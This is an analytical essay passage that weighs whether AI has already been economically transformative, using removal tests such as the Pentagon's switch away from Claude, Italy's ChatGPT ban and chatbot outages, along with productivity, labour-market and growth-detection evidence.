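The US military relied on Claude, which until early 2026 was the only AI model permitted to run in classified settings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, described in Fortune (2026) how he warned the defence secretary about depending on a single software provider with no alternative. He called it a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership.

Whether AI made decisions is much harder to establish. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and could summarise intelligence, but it had no connection to weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise said in June that a human makes the final decision.

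A person can still make the final decision about a target with little scrutiny. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many teams could work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. If software ranks the targets and people approve them from the top, though, the ranking heavily influences which ones are approved.

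One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials, as summarized by Newsweek, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

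Both explanations could be true. If someone entered an old record of a building and the software passed it on, a person should have caught the mistake, so both the record and the reliance on the software would be to blame. Still, the dispute gives Shehu some support, because the head of the company that made the model couldn't say what it had contributed to one of the most consequential decisions of the war. The strike might have gone the same way without AI, since armies bombed the wrong buildings from outdated maps long before Maven.

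### The removal test

A more direct way to judge how much a technology matters is to imagine removing it. One reply to the 2021 claim that existing AI was already transformative suggested that if every application of machine learning in the world were removed, the vast majority of people would see no difference, or even a slight improvement, because social media would be worse at manipulating their attention. The reply contrasted this with removing every computer, or electricity.

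The answer was quick, as its author said, and it underrated the machine learning of the time, without which card fraud would have risen and inboxes would have filled with spam. But the contrast with electricity was fair in 2021, and the test has an advantage over Jacobs's method because it measures what people would lose rather than how many things AI has affected.

The measured effect of removing AI depends on how long after the removal it is measured. If every lift in a city stopped for good this morning, the first day would be chaos. After thirty years, the city would have lower buildings. The loss would still be real, but much smaller than it seemed on the first day, and of a different kind. When judging whether a technology has been transformative, the dependence that matters is the loss that remains after people have adjusted.

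The economic historian Robert Fogel made the best-known calculation of this sort in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had thought the railways indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same farm products without them, using rivers, canals and wagons:

social saving = (cost without railways − cost with railways) × amount shipped

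He included costs that a freight bill leaves out, such as cargo lost on the way and the extra stocks that merchants would have needed while the canals were frozen. For farm products, he estimated the loss at about 2.7 percent of national output. If Americans had adjusted by digging some 5,000 more miles of canals and improving their roads, the loss would have fallen to about 1.8 percent.

Two features of the method carry over to AI. Fogel compared the railway with the next best alternative, rather than assuming that farmers would have no other way to ship their wheat to Chicago. He also kept the amount shipped the same, which tends to overstate the loss, because people would ship less if transport cost more. But his estimate leaves out whatever railways made possible apart from cheaper freight, such as factories that could exist only with a national market, and this omission tends to understate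 the loss.

The result is also a reason to be careful with the removal test. Few people would call railways a minor part of the industrial revolution, yet the country could have moved its farm freight without them and lost less than a year's growth. A similarly small number for AI would not rule out AI being part of a transformation, but it would be evidence against AI alone causing one.

### Italy bans ChatGPT

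The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. The block is a good natural experiment because it was unrelated to how useful Italians found the chatbot.

Within weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) wrote *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

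"Output" there means software releases, which are rare. A user who belonged to an organisation had about a 2.4 percent chance of publishing one on a given day, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. The paper's broader measures of work showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation. It would therefore be wrong to say that the ban halved the amount of code Italian programmers produced.

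Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced it with a larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They looked at Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban and the week after it. For each day, they recorded whether each user had done any work of a given kind, and then checked whether the Italians' figures had changed differently from everyone else's.

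Experienced programmers' overall output showed no systematic change, though they did a little less routine work such as fixing bugs. But on the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record some output, and its quality rose as well. The effect then shrank.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing the tool helped beginners because they had been losing time on wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which ChatGPT got 52 percent wrong and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time. The models of 2026 are far better at programming, so this particular finding probably no longer holds.

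The ban also removed AI only partially. Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. Anyone could still reach ChatGPT by disguising their location, and more Italians apparently started to do so. The ban took away one convenient way to use one product, four months after its launch. The experiment shows that Italian programmers did not depend on that product in April 2023. They still complained about losing an essential part of their daily routine, so complaints may be a poor measure of dependence.

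Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. A team from Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore found that shares in the most exposed Italian companies returned 8.7 percent less than similar European shares during the ban (WashU, 2023). Newer and smaller companies did worse than large established ones. The university describes this as perhaps the strongest evidence so far of the technology's transformative effect.

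The fall is too large to be explained by lost work. If investors value a company at fifteen times its yearly profit, a month's profit is about 0.6 percent of its value, so even a company that earned nothing that April should have lost far less than 8.7 percent. Investors may have feared a long ban or years of hostile regulation, or something else may have hit the same shares. Either way, the price mostly reflects what investors expected generative AI to be worth later.

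### When the chatbot goes down

Outages are a cleaner test than bans in one respect, because nobody expects them. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Lin Pengkai and two colleagues at Singapore Management University of eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, all while American stock markets were open. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, averaging about two hours. Share trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent.

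Trading fell about half an hour into a ChatGPT outage, and more sharply for companies that had published news that day. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. In the terms used above, they relied on it a little but had not handed it the decision. Professional investors reduced their trading more than small investors did.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors also traded less during ChatGPT outages. Their trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent. They made about 65 trades in a given share in an average five-minute interval, and about four fewer during an outage.

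Lin cites earlier research on power cuts. When about one in 200 American electricity customers lost power, share turnover fell by 3 to 7 percent on the first full day. Lin uses this rough comparison between different studies to show how large the ChatGPT effect was. As a removal test, it also indicates that trading depended far less on AI than on electricity in 2023. When ChatGPT failed for all its users, trading fell by a tenth for a couple of hours, while a power cut that reached half a percent of customers had an effect nearly as large for a whole day.

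A drop in trading may also not be much of a loss. An investor who waits two hours for the chatbot to come back can trade in the afternoon, and some may be better off not trading. But the studies do show that thousands of investors relied on the same supplier and slowed down together when it failed, which a survey of individual firms would miss.

Disruptions have become more common since. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives figures from the measurement company Ookla, which counted the days when user complaints about an AI service reached more than ten times their usual level. Four major AI apps had six such days between them in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Because the count depends on complaints, more people must be noticing when the service stops, but the increase reflects both growing reliance on AI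 and a supplier that was struggling to keep up.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The largest deliberate withdrawal of AI from working systems began in February 2026. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. PBS reported that President Trump then told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so because the software was already embedded in military platforms. The Pentagon also named the company a supply-chain risk.

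Civilian agencies mostly lost help with office work. FedScoop lists analytical reports and charts at the Commerce Department, a coding pilot at a national laboratory and document summaries at Customs and Border Protection. The military faced more work. People familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that its operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into models, rethink how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that any replacement worked as expected.

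Early accounts describe a real loss. In March an official told Air Force Times (2026) that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some jobs that Claude had done before, such as searching large datasets. Many people in the Pentagon had also been writing software with Claude's coding tool. A contractor who had helped the military adopt chatbots warned that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

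The military kept using Claude in the Iran war, according to CBS News reports relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. The word "Despite" is slightly misleading, since the order had given the Pentagon six months, but commanders evidently preferred not to switch Claude off mid-campaign. The Marine Corps moved sooner, and had said by 20 March that it would not use Claude within Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

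The Pentagon's move away from Claude took about seven months. Michael said that by 10 September roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court left the blacklisting in place later that month (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude around the start of October. It had meant to finish by the end of August but found the model in too many systems, according to BBC reporting relayed in Korean by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

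Michael said the move had "been great". He claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had reason not to admit that the troops missed Claude. Still, there is no evidence in the record of a lasting collapse in the military's work, and the switch went faster than the contractor's warning implied.

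A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow part was rebuilding what people had attached to the old model, getting security approval and retraining users. Kahn added that staff had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and might keep watching for those mistakes while the new model made different ones. That problem should fade as people get to know the replacement.

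All of this evidence concerns the loss of one supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so the episode shows only that it could manage without Claude. When it lost its only approved model, it hurried to find several more instead of going back to working without one, which may even suggest a deeper dependence on AI. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

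Anthropic's other customers got less warning in June. Anthropic disabled its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone after the government put export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Ten days later, parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, had also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Customers could again turn to rival models, though some may have had to accept a weaker one.

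The closest case to a loss of AI itself came in March, when people went back to Excel and got their work done more slowly. An unnamed official whom Vincent interviewed in September pays for Claude at home and says that 20 minutes with it there can replace four hours of work on government systems. Those systems also had AI, but they lacked useful additions such as agents and access to the official's inbox. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the benefit comes from how people connect the model to their work, and this official's colleagues had little of that benefit to lose.

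### A Fogel sum for generative AI

These numbers can be used to repeat Fogel's railway calculation, very roughly, for chatbots. Gallup found that 16 percent of employees use AI daily. If each of them saves an hour of an eight-hour day, which is the top of Fortune's range, removing the tools would be like losing 16 percent of an eighth, or 2 percent, of all working time. Since pay makes up a bit more than half of American output, the loss would be a little over 1 percent of output a year.

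The sum is rough and could be too high or too low. An hour a day is generous, and people would stop doing some AI-assisted work if it became more expensive. But the sum leaves out occasional users, as well as programs and analyses that nobody would have attempted without AI. It also leaves out the older machine learning in banks and grids, where the replacement would probably be the simpler statistics used before. Finally, it doesn't account for who makes decisions, which is the loss Shehu cares about most.

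Even so, a loss of 1 percent would be less than half the loss Fogel found for farm freight without the railways, and it would come from a technology that most people had never used four years earlier. It would also be far smaller than the loss from removing electricity, because nothing could replace electricity the way canals could have replaced railways.

The figure could rise without any improvement in AI, because the alternatives to it can get worse. In March 2026, the Pentagon's staff still knew how to search a dataset in Excel. If a generation of analysts never learns to do that, the same withdrawal will cause more disruption, and people will need longer to adjust.

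## Does the economy show a transformation, and should it by now?

Four years after ChatGPT came out, American statistics show a huge investment boom, a modest rise in productivity that mostly began before the chatbots did, and a poor job market for young office workers. Nothing in the statistics comes close to an industrial revolution. This is not strong evidence against the view that transformative AI has already arrived, because earlier transformations took decades to show up in economic statistics. How strong it is depends on how large a change the figures could have shown by now.

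### What the boom has added to output

Companies spend about $840 billion a year on American data centres and their equipment, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without this boom. In the model, data-centre building had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Rising share prices also made people richer and readier to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

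The economy is 0.6 percent larger in total than it would have been, rather than growing 0.6 points faster every year. The data-centre boom began in mid-2024 and took a little over two years to add its 0.3 percent, so it contributed less than 0.15 points of growth a year. If spending stopped rising, the effect would grow a little more and then level off.

The effect is small mainly because America imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their contents rose above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of that was spent on imports. The American accounts count a server from Taiwan as investment, then subtract it as an import.

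Fortune (2025) reported a far more dramatic figure, Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. The two estimates measure different things. The 92 percent is a share of a fairly low growth rate, and it does not account for what would have happened without the boom. Furman thought that lower interest rates and cheaper electricity might then have produced roughly half as much growth elsewhere.

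He also warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and can understate them, but doubling his estimate would still give only 1.2 percent. A bigger limitation is that he counts spending on data centres but not the effects of using them, so the 0.3 percent would be the same if the servers were never switched on.

Much more spending may follow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. The spending shows that investors expect a lot from AI, but investors in the telecommunications boom also expected a lot.

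### Has productivity risen?

American output per hour of work is growing at about its usual post-war pace, not the faster pace we would expect if AI were making people much more productive. Businesses outside farming produced 2.4 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

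The latest figures are too unsteady to add much. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gave the first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it to 4.9 percent about a month later. It also raised its estimate of growth over the full year, which had been 2.1 percent in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 1.3-point revision to the quarterly rate alone is larger than most of the AI effects that economists are looking for.

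Economists disagree about how much of the recent pickup in productivity comes from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI, though they still think large and lasting effects are likely. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had also seen no gains in the national figures, but changed his reading in March 2026 after a big upward revision. Furman thinks you can see signs of a gain "if you squint".

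Total factor productivity, a stricter measure, shows less sign of a transformation. It is the part of output growth that extra labour and extra machinery don't explain, and the San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also removes the effect of working existing people and machines harder. That version grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The series is noisy, so one year of it doesn't prove much.

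Comparing industries is more informative, because AI should help some of them before others. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted American industries by how much of their work AI can do. Productivity has grown faster in the group where AI can do the most, which includes finance and professional services, than in groups that include construction and hotels. But the groups' trends have been fairly steady over time, and the gap existed before generative AI, so it is poor evidence of the technology's effects. Soto, Thieu and Allen conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase".

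### Profits, revenue and electricity

Few companies have profited much from AI yet. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 37 percent of respondents said AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and called its impact significant. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive.

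Some of that personal gain may be imaginary, or it may go into work that earns the company nothing. Competition could also explain the difference. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, clients will eventually pay less for contracts, and the firms' profits may end up where they started. AI would then have changed legal work greatly without the change appearing in this survey, so flat profits are weaker evidence against a transformation than flat productivity would be.

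The companies that sell AI are growing extremely fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At an annual rate that is $68 billion, which would be about 0.2 percent of American GDP if all of it counted as American output, but not all of it does. Customers must get more benefit than they pay for, since most of them wouldn't buy otherwise, but revenue doesn't measure how much more.

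A takeoff could appear in an AI company's revenue well before it appeared in GDP. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent from the previous quarter. At that pace it would multiply almost fivefold every year, reaching nearly 1 percent of today's GDP after one year and about 20 percent after three. But growth had slowed sharply, from about 144 percent the quarter before, and Anthropic went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million.

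Data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). This demand is a serious problem for a power company in Virginia, but as a measure of transformation it shows only how much power AI needs to run, and a technology can matter a great deal while using very little power.

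### Jobs and pay

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimate that America has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, a shortfall of 4 to 5 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

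Neither organisation claims that AI explains the whole gap. By April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for five months, but the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5 percent in about a year, and companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree. Any of these could have produced the same turning point. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that a fifteen-year trend would otherwise have continued.

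*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

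Interest rates do not easily explain the growing gap, since they peaked long before mid-2026, and the pattern holds when technology companies are excluded. But it weakens when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for differences in education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call it a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

New graduates have had similar trouble. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its earlier graduates had gone into, so that AI itself couldn't affect the ratings. The September version of their paper, *Graduating Into Disruption*, reports that graduates from the most exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them end up in lower-paying industries. But LinkedIn profiles show graduates from 2021 onwards entering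 exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, with gaps that opened before ChatGPT existed. Something other than chatbots must have started that decline, though AI may since have made it worse.

All of these studies compare jobs that AI could affect with jobs that it couldn't, but it is better to know which employers use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. The average effect on earnings and hours was zero, and the estimates rule out effects above 2 percent after two years. This was true even for daily users.

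Employment has weakened for young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, much as it has for their American counterparts. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut junior jobs any more than those that didn't. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI is to blame for the lack of entry-level jobs.

The Danish study isn't conclusive. Its records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and the gap in America has grown since. Comparing users with non-users also misses effects common to both groups. If a company that had never bought a chatbot stopped hiring juniors because its managers expected AI to replace them, the study would count it as a non-user even though AI had influenced its hiring. Still, the study provides direct evidence on effects in the jobs where they should have appeared first.

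In the Danish study, about 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new work that chatbots had created, such as checking AI output or writing rules for using AI. Jobs were changing while pay and hours stayed the same.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They found 6.7 percent lower real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023 and no loss of jobs, whereas the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for young workers and no clear change in basic pay. Edlich and Slok's largest wage effect is among low-paid service workers, which is a bit odd because AI is used most in programming and analysis. I would put less weight on their findings than on the Danish result.

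The best causal estimate of AI's effect on output comes from European firms. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find that adoption raises output per worker by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs. Well-run companies are more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would mix the effect of AI with that of good management. To avoid this, they match each European firm with similar American ones and use the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt. Their data run from 2019 to 2024 and count "big data analytics" as AI, so much of the gain may come from older software. The method also assumes that nothing else was helping the same kinds of firm in both Europe and America.

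A 4 percent productivity gain is good for a company, but it is another one-time increase in the level of productivity. If every firm in an economy made the same gain over ten years, productivity would grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster for that decade, then return to its earlier growth rate.

The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of businesses used AI in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries. Humlum and Vestergaard say the same research found little perceived effect on employment or productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives were more positive, but perceived larger gains than could be measured.

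Even if AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing jobs, that would be about 1 percent of American employment, which is small next to the major economic transitions of the past. Farming's share of American workers, for example, fell from around 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today.

### How long did steam, electricity and computers take?

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated how much steam power added to British growth, period by period. His method, growth accounting, adds the growth in steam engines and railways per worker, weighted by their share of national income, to the improvement in the technology, weighted by its share of output.

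| Period | Steam's contribution to British productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth for about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned a great deal of coal, and a mill owner beside a good river was often better off with a waterwheel. The larger gains came with railways and with high-pressure engines that needed much less fuel. Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year to growth.

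These numbers support the already-arrived view in one way, since someone looking for steam's effect in the British growth figures of 1820 would have found nothing. But they also show that steam's effect was still small in 1820, because Crafts did not find a large effect that people at the time had missed.

Electricity was also slow to raise productivity in American factories, but the rise was large when it came in the 1920s. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) estimates that annual productivity growth was about 5 percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and the spread of electric motors accounts statistically for about half of that increase. Part of the delay arose because the best electric factories were single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and owners did not want to spend money replacing sound multi-storey mills.

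Computers are the most recent case, and economists were looking for their effect on growth. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then roughly doubled, from about 1.5 percent a year between 1974 and 1995 to about 3 percent between 1995 and 2004. Few people noticed at first. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would turn out to have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. The boom was already well under way by then, as Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. In 1999 the economist Robert Gordon still argued that the improvement was confined to the manufacture of computers. It took until the end of the decade, four or five years after the change began, for most forecasters to raise their estimates of long-run growth.

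If economists took that long to see a doubling of productivity growth, four years without a visible rise since ChatGPT can't rule out a change of the same size that began recently. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argued in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that central bankers have to look for early indicators because transformations take time. However, the comparison with the earlier case works only for technologies that eventually raised growth.

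### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can even make productivity look worse for a while, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To get much out of a general-purpose technology, companies have to train staff, reorganise work and build up data. These are investments that pay off later, but the national accounts mostly don't record them as output.

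Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day. It moves five of them to redesigning its procedures around AI. Measured output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the five are producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs, and everyone now produces 10 percent more. Output rises from 95 to 110, or nearly 16 percent. Statisticians first understate the company's progress and then overstate it, because they don't count the redesign as output when the company makes it or as an input when the company uses it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

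For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = (unmeasured investment ÷ output) × its growth rate − (income from unmeasured capital ÷ output) × growth of that capital

Early on, companies increase their unmeasured investment quickly but have little of the resulting capital in use, so true productivity growth is higher than measured growth. Later, the capital in use has the larger effect, and measured growth is higher than true growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this to computers and estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

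The Danish study, with its training programmes, new checking tasks and flat pay, fits the first half of the curve well, and so does the McKinsey survey. But a technology that never reached the second half would look the same at this stage, because companies can reorganise around a tool for years and gain very little from it.

The J-curve could also hide only a percentage point or so of growth, roughly enough to conceal another computer revolution. For 19 percent growth to look like 3 percent, unmeasured investment would have to increase in a single year by about 16 percent of the previous year's output. That is more than six times what America spends in a year on data centres and everything in them, and the increase would have to be repeated, on a larger scale, every year that the growth stayed hidden. This investment would take so many people away from their normal work that nobody could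 miss it.

### Slow sectors

Others argue that the big rise may never come, because the parts of the economy that AI can't improve will hold back the rest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time. As other things get cheaper to make, a growing share of workers and spending goes to whatever still takes as much labour as before.

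In a simple example, an economy starts with half its workers producing things AI can help with and half producing things it can't, such as care for the elderly, and people always want the two in equal amounts. Productivity grows by 20 percent a year in the first group and not at all in the second. The whole economy grows by 9 percent in the first year, but growth falls to under 3 percent in the tenth year and about 0.5 percent in the twentieth, because workers keep moving to the slow group, where the shortage is. Even if the fast group became infinitely productive, total output would only double. The same arithmetic limits Davidson's takeoff when some tasks still need people.

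The assumption of equal amounts is extreme, because growth would hold up better if cheap AI tutoring led people to want more tutoring and fewer restaurant meals. A less extreme model by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, which Aldasoro and colleagues cite, puts the gain from AI at between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points a year once slow sectors are included. Slow sectors existed throughout the industrial revolution too, and growth still rose, partly because machines kept spreading to new kinds of work. The argument therefore depends on AI staying out of the slow half of the economy, and cheap, capable robots would bring it into most of that half.

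Slow sectors can explain why huge gains in software might leave GDP almost unchanged. But when Soto and colleagues compared industries, they found that the gains are hard to detect even in the fast sectors. Slow sectors can't explain that, so a supporter of the already-arrived view has to appeal to the J-curve or bad measurement.

### How long a change in growth takes to detect

Growth varies from year to year because of recessions, oil prices and data errors. A simple calculation shows how long a real change can go undetected in this noise. It assumes that the old trend is known exactly, and that each year's growth differs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, unrelated to the year before. An economist averages growth since the supposed change and announces that it has risen only if the old trend had less than a 5 percent chance of producing an average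 that high.

Averaging over *n* years shrinks the noise to 1.5/√n. The average has to be 1.645 times that amount above the old trend to pass the test. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the true rise has to be another 0.842 times that amount higher. This gives:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 1.5 ÷ rise in growth)²

| Rise in growth (points a year) | A change of about this size | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|
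| 0.3 | Steam in Britain, 1870–1910 | 155 |
| 0.4 | Every firm gains 4 percent over ten years | 87 |
| 0.9 | World growth before and after the industrial revolution, in Cotra's figures | 17 |
| 1 | | 14 |
| 1.5 | American productivity after 1995 | 6 |
| 2 | The boost that supporters of the process version hoped for | 3.5 |
| 16 | From 3 percent growth to 19 percent | 1 |

The number of years needed to detect a rise is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a rise three times as large takes a ninth of the time. The formula gives about three weeks for the last row, but an annual figure takes a year to collect. The estimate for 1995 is close to what happened, which is some evidence that the assumed noise is about right.

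In practice, detection from national figures would usually take longer, because nobody knows the old trend exactly and one bad year often follows another. Productivity growth has been about 0.8 percentage points higher since 2019 than in the previous cycle, but this rise has lasted seven years and would take about 22 to confirm.

Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out a 2 percent effect on pay within two years because their detailed data let them compare thousands of people who used chatbots with thousands who didn't. Their null result is therefore much more informative about small effects than four years of ordinary GDP growth.

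### What the figures mean for each position

The already-arrived view is surprisingly defensible if it compares AI's contribution to growth, in percentage points, with that of the industrial revolution. If AI had begun adding 0.9 points to annual growth when ChatGPT came out, the effect would probably go unnoticed until about 2040. But computers added more than that after 1995, and hardly anyone considers the late 1990s as transformative as the invention of farming. If the view instead claims the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition, it is wrong about the present, because annual growth of 20 or 30 percent would have been obvious in the first year.

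The evidence counts more strongly against the process version, in which the transition began with GPT-3.5. Its supporters hoped for productivity growth of 4 percent a year instead of 2. If that had started with ChatGPT, we would have had a better than 80 percent chance of seeing it by now, but growth over the latest year was 2.4 percent. Supporters can still argue that the boost starts later, as the J-curve would suggest, but that would also move the date of arrival later.

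The figures are mostly not evidence against Shehu's claim, because it isn't about output. They do show that society hasn't become much richer, so if it has changed as much as she fears, this is the first transition on that scale without a large increase in wealth.

World output hasn't yet doubled within four years, as it would in a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but that doubling could still be a few years away. AI revenue is tiny next to GDP but has been multiplying fast. His kind of takeoff would have to begin this way, but so would a bubble. Ordinary economic growth is still very little evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

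Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the record best. They expected wide use, reorganised tasks, small gains inside companies and almost no visible effect in the national figures at this stage. But they also consider four years a short time, and a rise of 0.3 points a year, which would be consistent with their view, would take well over a century to confirm.

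## Do the claims of AGI and of a self-improvement loop hold up?

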